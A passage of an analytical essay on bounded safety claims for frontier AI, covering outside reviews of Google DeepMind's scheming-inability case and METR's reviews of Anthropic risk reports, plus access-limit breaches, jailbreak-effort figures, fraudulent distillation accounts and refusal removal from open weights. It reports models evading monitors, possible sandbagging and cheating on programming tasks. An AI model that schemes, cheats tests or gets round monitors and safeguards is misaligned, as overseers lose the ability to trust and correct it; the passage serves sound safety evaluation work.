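The developer can also reduce r_out without learning anything more about the model. If the developer's monitoring stops nine out of ten breaches before they do harm, r_out is at most 0.1, even if every breach it misses ends in disaster. The developer can test the monitoring by staging breaches, though real attackers may hide better than its testers.

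Whether a total risk of 0.006 is an improvement depends on what the developer would have done without the limits. If it would have released the same model anyway, at a risk of several percent, the limits have reduced the risk even though they sometimes fail. If it would have withheld the model, the limits have added a risk of up to 0.006 by making the release look acceptable. Sceptics and supporters often seem to assume different alternatives, and better tests of the boundary won't settle who is right.

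The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and mainly about these:

- Can people outside the company test the boundary, and do they find what the developer reported?
- How often do users get round limits on access and purpose, and how many of those breaches does the developer notice?
- What still restrains a customer who runs the model on his own machines?
- Do limits on an agent's tools hold when the agent itself looks for a way past them, and do stronger models get past them more often?
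- How soon do new attacks and scaffolds make an estimate of *b* or r_in out of date?
- When somebody reports a breach, does anyone with authority restrict the system?
- How often does a single failure, such as the theft of the weights, break several bounds or several companies' claims at once?

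## What outside reviewers found when they examined bounded claims

Outside reviewers have examined very few bounded claims in any depth. The best-documented review is of a 2025 safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers worked almost entirely from the published paper and found serious gaps. METR had much more access when it reviewed three risk arguments by Anthropic. It agreed with the main conclusion each time but objected to parts of the reasoning.

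### Google DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) published the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Their top claim is that a "model X" could not do severe harm in a "deployment Y", even with misaligned goals. This is an inability argument, so they did not have to show that the model's goals were good.

The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. The reasoning goes as follows:

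1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind tested for both abilities, although its argument holds if the model lacks either one. The company based the threshold of top human stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employer, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

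*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, and on a longer task requiring strategic rule-breaking. A test of "decision sabotage" was less reassuring, because current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

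In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Current models did not do these things reliably, and Google DeepMind concluded that these models were almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming.

### What the reviewers could not find out

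Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Much of what they found concerned the bounds:

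| Part of the claim | What Google DeepMind stated | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A safety case, which the model's documentation cites | Whether anyone used it to decide on deployment |
| System | "Model X", with tests of particular models | Whether X includes tools, memory and safeguards |
| Setting | Internal deployment | Which teams, tasks and oversight this covers |
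| Harm | Severe harm | How large a harm counts, and whether accidents or human misuse do |
| Period | The near future, including immediate successors within four months | Why four months, and what would end the claim sooner |

A claim about "internal deployment" covers one research company if the term means Google DeepMind, but about 185,000 employees and the code behind Android, Chrome and Search if it means all of Google. A single bad change to that code could reach billions of people.

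To work out what the system was, the reviewers modelled it themselves as eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the people who can intervene. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself. The others can supply some abilities the language model lacks. A prompt may include information about where the model is running, and a scaffold may link harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence, so a model that fails when tested alone might do better in use.

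The claim also did not define harm, so the reviewers could not check it as written. In another paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as ones that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

As for the period, the model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, and the company was trying to improve some of them. Customers want a model that can plan, understand people's beliefs and make sense of its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

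There are reasons to discount these criticisms somewhat. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, and the team set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends to counter confirmation bias. They also judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, though it may have been exploratory research. They praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. But under any standard, a reader cannot apply the claim without knowing what X and Y are.

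### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also criticised the argument's first step, that severe harm requires stealth at the level of top humans. Google DeepMind had supported this by claiming that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

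The reviewers offered two counter-examples in which people caused large losses without exceptional stealth, because they had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

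Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts as severe. Both incidents were accidents, while the safety case was mainly about deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could submit the same kind of faulty update and call it a mistake. The CrowdStrike incident shows that such an update can pass a company's checks, so a model would need only enough stealth to get one bad change approved. It would still have to find a change that did enough damage, and the accident doesn't show that this is easy.

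Barrett and colleagues also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros to a trader who hid his positions. That case is closer to scheming because the trader deliberately concealed what he was doing.

If the first step is wrong, the tests provide much weaker evidence of safety. A model could score well below a top human on stealth and still be stealthy enough to cause severe harm. The reviewers also identified routes to severe harm that require neither ability, such as an engineer giving a coding agent too much access. Google DeepMind could address some of these objections by limiting its top-level claim to scheming, as most of its paper does, but it would then need a separate argument to cover accidents.

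### How much the test results prove

To judge the tests, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it:

strength of evidence = P(results | ability absent) ÷ P(results | ability present)

The reviewers gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective. They also objected to counting eleven awareness tests as eleven pieces of evidence. To see why, take an invented example in which each failure is three times as likely if the model lacks awareness. Eleven independent failures would give a likelihood ratio of 3¹¹, or about 177,000. But nine of the tests check nearly the same thing, so there are only about three distinct tests, and the ratio is 3³, or 27.

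The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, those on removing traces and evading a monitor, meaningfully supported the claim. A model could fail the rule-breaking task because it plans badly, and the decision test measured persuasion more than stealth. Overall, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their ratings for awareness followed the same pattern.

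Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers list 20 defeaters in their check of the argument's logic, and the company had already named ten of them. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk those ten left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that better tests of the same kind would be enough. Engineers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can show this only by testing a system from outside. It would take about three billion tests without a failure, by the earlier arithmetic. The reviewers also wanted evidence about the company, including how it controls changes to the model and who can overrule commercial pressure.

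### What METR found with more access

METR's three reviews of Anthropic show what a company's cooperation adds. Two cover sabotage risk, the risk that a model's misaligned autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The third covers the risk from a model that can automate research.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Models covered | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and similar later models | Agreed, with three significant issues |
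| March 2026 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Claude Opus 4.6, and similar later models | Agreed, with two major disagreements about evidence |
| May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

Anthropic provided unredacted drafts and an internal review for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised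 parts of its report.

An outsider with only the public report could not have made that correction. But METR depended heavily on Anthropic's answers. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it interviewed only one employee to check the answers on its list.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outside reviewer can check the bounds of a safety claim. Anthropic listed conditions under which its assessment would also apply to later models. The 2025 report had included the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, with possibly weaker safeguards, but METR noticed that this condition was now missing. Without it, Anthropic's argument that Claude would not sabotage research at other AI companies was much weaker.

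METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the evidence within the claim's stated bounds. Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR was uncertain, because the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, including cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

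The other major disagreement was about what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially answered that this was likely or already possible, but revised or clarified their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. One of the five employees had also never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. METR expected the company to correct it.

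METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it could. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but the evidence from public use was not available on the day of release. METR likewise said it would have been less confident about sabotage without several weeks of public use.

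The reviews were also late. METR published its conclusion on automated research on 8 May 2026, and that conclusion did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had issued a separate risk document a month earlier.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews but did not, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

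### Stating what an audit can conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to clarify what an outside review involved, because a reader told that outsiders "reviewed" a claim may not know whether they read a paper or interviewed staff. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. At the fourth level, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

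The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. It recommends the second, which uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even METR's reviews probably belong near the bottom of this scale, because METR had to trust many answers it could not verify.

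Under the proposal, each audit finding would also state its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer held. This would stop a company from using an old review to reassure people about a changed model, provided somebody monitors the assumptions. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or audit AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, though they also want safeguards for auditors' independence and a body to oversee auditors.

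### Claims that others can reproduce

Another proposal would limit a claim according to how much of its evidence others can check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address one of the main machine-learning conferences. They complain that researchers can usually rerun an ordinary benchmark but not the tests behind a claim that a model is safe to release. They would require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope, the materials needed to check it, and one of three tiers of disclosure:

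- **Public:** anyone can rerun the tests, and the claim receives full empirical support.
- **Controlled:** publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials. The claim receives strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** not even a confidential panel can see the materials. The authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

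The third tier is the most useful part because it discourages secrecy without forcing anyone to publish instructions for a weapon. A developer could still withhold its tests, but it would have to make a weaker claim.

The rule would cover only papers submitted to the conference, but companies usually make their release decisions in their own reports. Reproducing a test also doesn't show that it measures the right thing. Other researchers can rerun Google DeepMind's public tests, but they would still be running nine versions of the configuration-file task.

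### Real bounds and nominal ones

Supporters of bounded claims can point out that the reviewers had specific claims to challenge. Because Google DeepMind named the two abilities its argument depended on, the reviewers could look for severe harm that required neither. METR could notice a missing condition because Anthropic had listed its conditions earlier. Precise claims are also easier to correct. Three days after issuing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system.

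Sceptics can object that a phrase like "deployment Y" restricts nothing. One way to test a bound is to imagine an event and ask whether the bound covers it. Suppose Gemini, working for the Android team, wrote an update that caused $900 million of damage. Nobody could tell from the published case whether the Android team was part of the deployment, whether the harm was severe or whether an accident counted, so those bounds were nominal. Anthropic's limit to Opus 4.6 and less capable models is a better bound because it clearly excluded Mythos Preview.

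In Google DeepMind's case, the sceptics are therefore right about the setting and the harm, while the supporters are right about the structure of the argument. The reviewers spotted many of the scope problems on their first reading, so the company could probably have fixed some of them with little effort. Fixing the rest might make the claim too narrow to be useful. The evidence moderately supports a claim about how Gemini performs on particular tests, but someone deciding whether to let thousands of engineers use it needs to know how it would perform in their work.

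A second review of the same case would help show which problem is more serious. Google DeepMind could fill in X and Y, define the harm and justify the period, and the reviewers could then repeat their work. If most of their objections disappeared, the main problem was the drafting. If the fuller description included tools and uses that the tests had never covered, the evidence had a gap that was hard to see under the original bounds.

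Two teams could also review the same claim separately, to show how many faults a single team misses. If each team found 20 faults and 10 of them were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, so the teams together would have found 30 and missed about 10. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, when both teams will notice the obvious ones.

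A model that the public never uses would be a harder test. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, says the company's report covers an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. METR could not rely on months of public experience with such a model, so a review would show whether Anthropic's own evidence was enough.

Reviewers could also return when a claim expires and compare its bounds with how people used the model. They would need the access logs, the list of connected tools and the incident records. For the claim about the twenty security firms, they could check whether anyone outside those firms had used the model, and whether the developer had noticed.

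## Whether access and use limits hold on hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can try to prevent a scope breach, detect one that has happened, and end it. A developer can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. In the sceptics' inequality, prevention lowers *b*, the chance of a breach, while detecting and ending a breach quickly lowers r_out, the chance of harm after one.

Breaches also matter more as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI tests in which OpenAI models without safeguards attacked a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than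 AISI intended, so many real companies may be harder to attack. Even so, someone who gets past the limits on the Astra models gains much more than they would have with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six means of enforcement

Usage terms are the easiest limits to impose. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, for example, bars approved customers from extending their access to their own customers or products. A rule like this deters honest firms and gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but OpenAI needs some other way to find out whether a firm is breaking it.

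Identity checks tie an account to a real person or organisation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to provide a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. These checks make it harder to open many accounts, and they give investigators a name if an account is misused. They don't show who is using the account later, or why.

Vetted-access programmes give the developer more evidence about a user's purpose. For instance, a penetration-testing firm can show Anthropic its accreditation. But the developer is vetting the firm, and has to rely on it to vet its own staff.

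Classifiers are models that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They apply to everyone, including someone using a stolen password. However, they mostly have only the text to judge by, so they miss phishing emails that look ordinary.

Account monitoring looks at many conversations together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for data analysis, which is harmless once but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. This monitoring needs stored data and often works only after the model has answered. The developer can then ban the account, but the person may open another.

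Regional blocks exclude customers by location or ownership. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The block works only if Anthropic knows who the customer is, and a reseller in another country can hide that.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access for defensive security work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such capabilities and that, to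 its knowledge, no other developer had either. The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on who had access.

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they were a handful of people in a private online forum, and they used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

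According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The start date, the regular use and the apparent involvement of someone working for a contractor all come from Bloomberg, to which the group showed screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg also described the group as still having access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. Nobody appears to have published the outcome of Anthropic's investigation.

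If Bloomberg was right, the group got past the access limits on the first day and kept its access for about two weeks or more. Detection may also have failed, because Anthropic did not make clear in its statement whether it knew about the breach before the reporters did. The group apparently did no damage, but only because its members did not want to.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people each have an independent one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in during the validity window. The chance of at least one breach is then 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

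### The programme that replaced Glasswing

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for vetted security teams in October 2026. The new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and each higher tier has fewer automatic blocks.

To test the tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten tasks from a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations and let it try each task five times under each tier's safeguards. The results below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and, for the highest tier, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

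| Tier | Permitted work | Approved users per organisation | Tasks completed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Code review, fixing known flaws | Not applicable | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems | 75 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | 67.6%, measured with no safeguards |

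The blocks differ between tiers, but at the Red Team tier the model did as well as it would have without safeguards. That tier still blocks some uses, such as deploying ransomware. For most other attacks, the classifiers would do little to stop an impostor who obtained a Red Team account, so the developer would have to rely on vetting and monitoring.

The zero in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the earlier arithmetic for clean tests, the true success rate could be as high as 6% after 50 trials without a success, and possibly higher here because five attempts at the same task aren't independent. The benchmark also measures whether a model can carry out an operation, not whether a determined person can disguise one.

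Several of the programme's rules limit how access can spread. If an organisation exceeds its cap on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the cap. Access keys for the Defense tier expire within seven days, and the tier stops allowing them on 15 December 2026. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

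Other rules depend on customers reporting truthfully. Organisations in the two higher tiers must "attest" that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic can look up an accreditation in a public register, but it can't easily check who uses a staff member's laptop.

The caps also apply to each organisation rather than to the whole programme. If each user has a one in a thousand chance of a breach, an organisation with 75 users has a 7% chance of at least one. A hundred such organisations have 7,500 users and, together, a more than 99.9% chance of at least one breach.

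Monitoring has a gap too. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without retention. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support human review of safety flags, only these exempt organisations can join for now. They may well be trustworthy, but if the wrong person gains access to one of their accounts, Anthropic will have fewer records to investigate.

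### The June 2026 restrictions

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

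Anthropic's statement doesn't establish that it disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The company said only that it had to do so "to ensure compliance". VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* attributes to Anthropic the explanation that it could not apply a nationality limit reliably in real time, but the statement doesn't include this explanation. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive itself did not order a general shutdown.

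Anthropic may still have shut everything down partly because checking users' nationality was difficult. It described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it acted on the day it received the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised companies to evaluate whether they needed controls for assessing users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. But Anthropic might also have acted out of legal caution, or because it could not run the models without its foreign staff.

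Even the October programme would not fully solve the problem. A passport shows an individual applicant's nationality, but when an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying. The organisation's administrator then adds the other users, so a limit on nationality would depend partly on the customer's checks.

The government and Anthropic also disagreed about what counted as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. At launch, it had acknowledged that narrow jailbreaks were possible and claimed only that nobody had yet found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. That claim still held, but the government evidently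 thought a narrower failure justified withdrawing the model. A bounded claim could prevent some of this disagreement by stating how broad a jailbreak must be to count as a breach.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained offline that day. The more dangerous model came back first because the government trusted a short list of users more than it trusted safeguards for the public.

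On the same day, OpenAI said that at the administration's request it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal process and expected wider availability within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing the customers without any law, process or oversight. OpenAI had not named the customers, so outsiders couldn't check whether the list was sensible or whether anyone else was using the model.

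The shutdown shows how quickly a developer can end access to a hosted model, but it also cut off every legitimate customer. A developer that can identify the accounts in breach can block those accounts instead.

### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that only a small group of testers would initially have access for advanced cyber work. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name those organisations. OpenAI planned to extend this access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get the model itself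 within days of the first organisations.

Outsiders needed access to Mythos Preview before they could misuse it, but anyone with a ChatGPT subscription can use Astra. OpenAI therefore has to stop ordinary customers from using the abilities it reserves for approved ones. It uses refusals, classifiers and later account reviews, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of successful attacks in real use could be higher or lower, because some attackers will find better prompts and other safeguards will catch some of the requests that the model accepts. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Those interruptions give OpenAI a commercial reason to relax the safeguards, so a safety claim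 based on the launch settings should state that any loosening requires re-assessment.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

AISI's red team measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

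The 40-fold figure in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harms. He attributes the improvements to effort and investment by developers, not to more capable models. A developer therefore can't cite the five-hour figure in a claim about fraud or harassment.

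Later results are mixed. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

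Needing six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak would deter a curious teenager but not a government. It also gives the developer time to notice the attempt, if the attacker is using accounts the developer monitors. But someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, and then the next person needs almost no effort. A measurement of the effort needed to find a jailbreak is therefore most useful in a claim that also specifies how quickly the developer will block it.

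### Fraudulent accounts

The best public figures on evasion come from Anthropic's reports about companies copying its models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which is legitimate with permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said the companies got round its regional block through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

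Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Detecting the campaign helped Anthropic study it, but MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges by the end.

Anthropic said in February that it had improved its detection and strengthened checks on the types of account that such campaigns most often exploited. It then reported a larger campaign, which it linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, reports that the campaign involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, and that Alibaba had no comment. Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June, which works out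 at an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Anthropic made these accusations and used them to argue for government action against its rivals. But other American developers describe similar behaviour. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions. If Anthropic's numbers are even roughly right, its regional block did not keep out well-funded companies.

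In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had also used Claude in a spying campaign, attacking about thirty organisations and breaking into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts over the following ten days as it investigated. The bans ended this use of Claude, but only after the group had broken into those few organisations.

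### Why bans need identity checks

A simple model shows how prevention and enforcement depend on each other. Let *s* be the chance that an attacker's request succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed request leads the developer to close his account. If he keeps trying until he succeeds or loses the account, his chance of success is

s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

Suppose *s* is 8.5%, the share of requests that Astra failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests. The values of *d* are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that no other safeguard intervenes.

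| Chance that a failed request closes the account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 48% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 16% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 63% |

Without bans, a refusal rate of 91.5% only delays a persistent attacker. Bans help a great deal if the attacker has one account, but much less if he has ten. Strengthening bans may achieve little without identity checks, which make replacement accounts harder to get. Closing accounts after half of all refused requests will also lock out many legitimate security workers.

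### The figures a claim would need

Anthropic's reports on copying give the number of fraudulent accounts it found, but not the number it missed or the total number of accounts. Nobody outside the company can calculate a breach rate from them. For a claim to state its own breach rate, the developer would have to publish, for each access level and validity window:

- how many people and accounts had access;
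- how many breaches it confirmed, and of what kind;
- what share of staged breaches its monitoring detected;
- how long breaches lasted before detection, and how long it then took to end them;
- how many banned users returned.

Suppose a developer has 6,000 vetted users and confirms nine breaches in six months. It hires testers to stage 40 breaches, and its monitoring catches 24 of them, or 60%. Dividing nine by 0.6 gives an estimate of 15 real breaches, or one for every 400 users. The true number is probably higher if real intruders hide better than the testers.

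The developer would also need to describe how serious each breach was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that could help do this for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The scores are not probabilities, and the same jailbreak may score lower in two years because existing tools will have improved. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

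With 15 expected breaches, *b* for the whole programme is practically 1, so the developer can't honestly claim that its limits will hold. It can still make a claim about how much outsiders will be able to do. If the average breach lasts ten days, outsiders have about 150 days of access in total, and ending each breach in one day would reduce that to 15 days. Fifteen days of access might be acceptable for a model that helps people write malware slowly, but not for one that can take over a company's network in 15 hours.

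## Whether limits hold when others run the model

A developer that hosts its own model can stop a breach of the stated limits because it controls the servers. It loses some or all of that control when it publishes the weights, when another company builds a product on the model, or when a government insists on deciding how to use the model.

### After the weights are public

A hosted model's filters, identity checks and monitoring are separate programs that run on the developer's servers and don't come with the weights. People who download the weights can use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out.

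Refusal training comes with the weights, but people can remove it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one pattern that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Someone who does this to a downloaded model no longer needs a jailbreak and can share the altered copy.

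Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so the filtering doesn't stop a person who already has the right documents.

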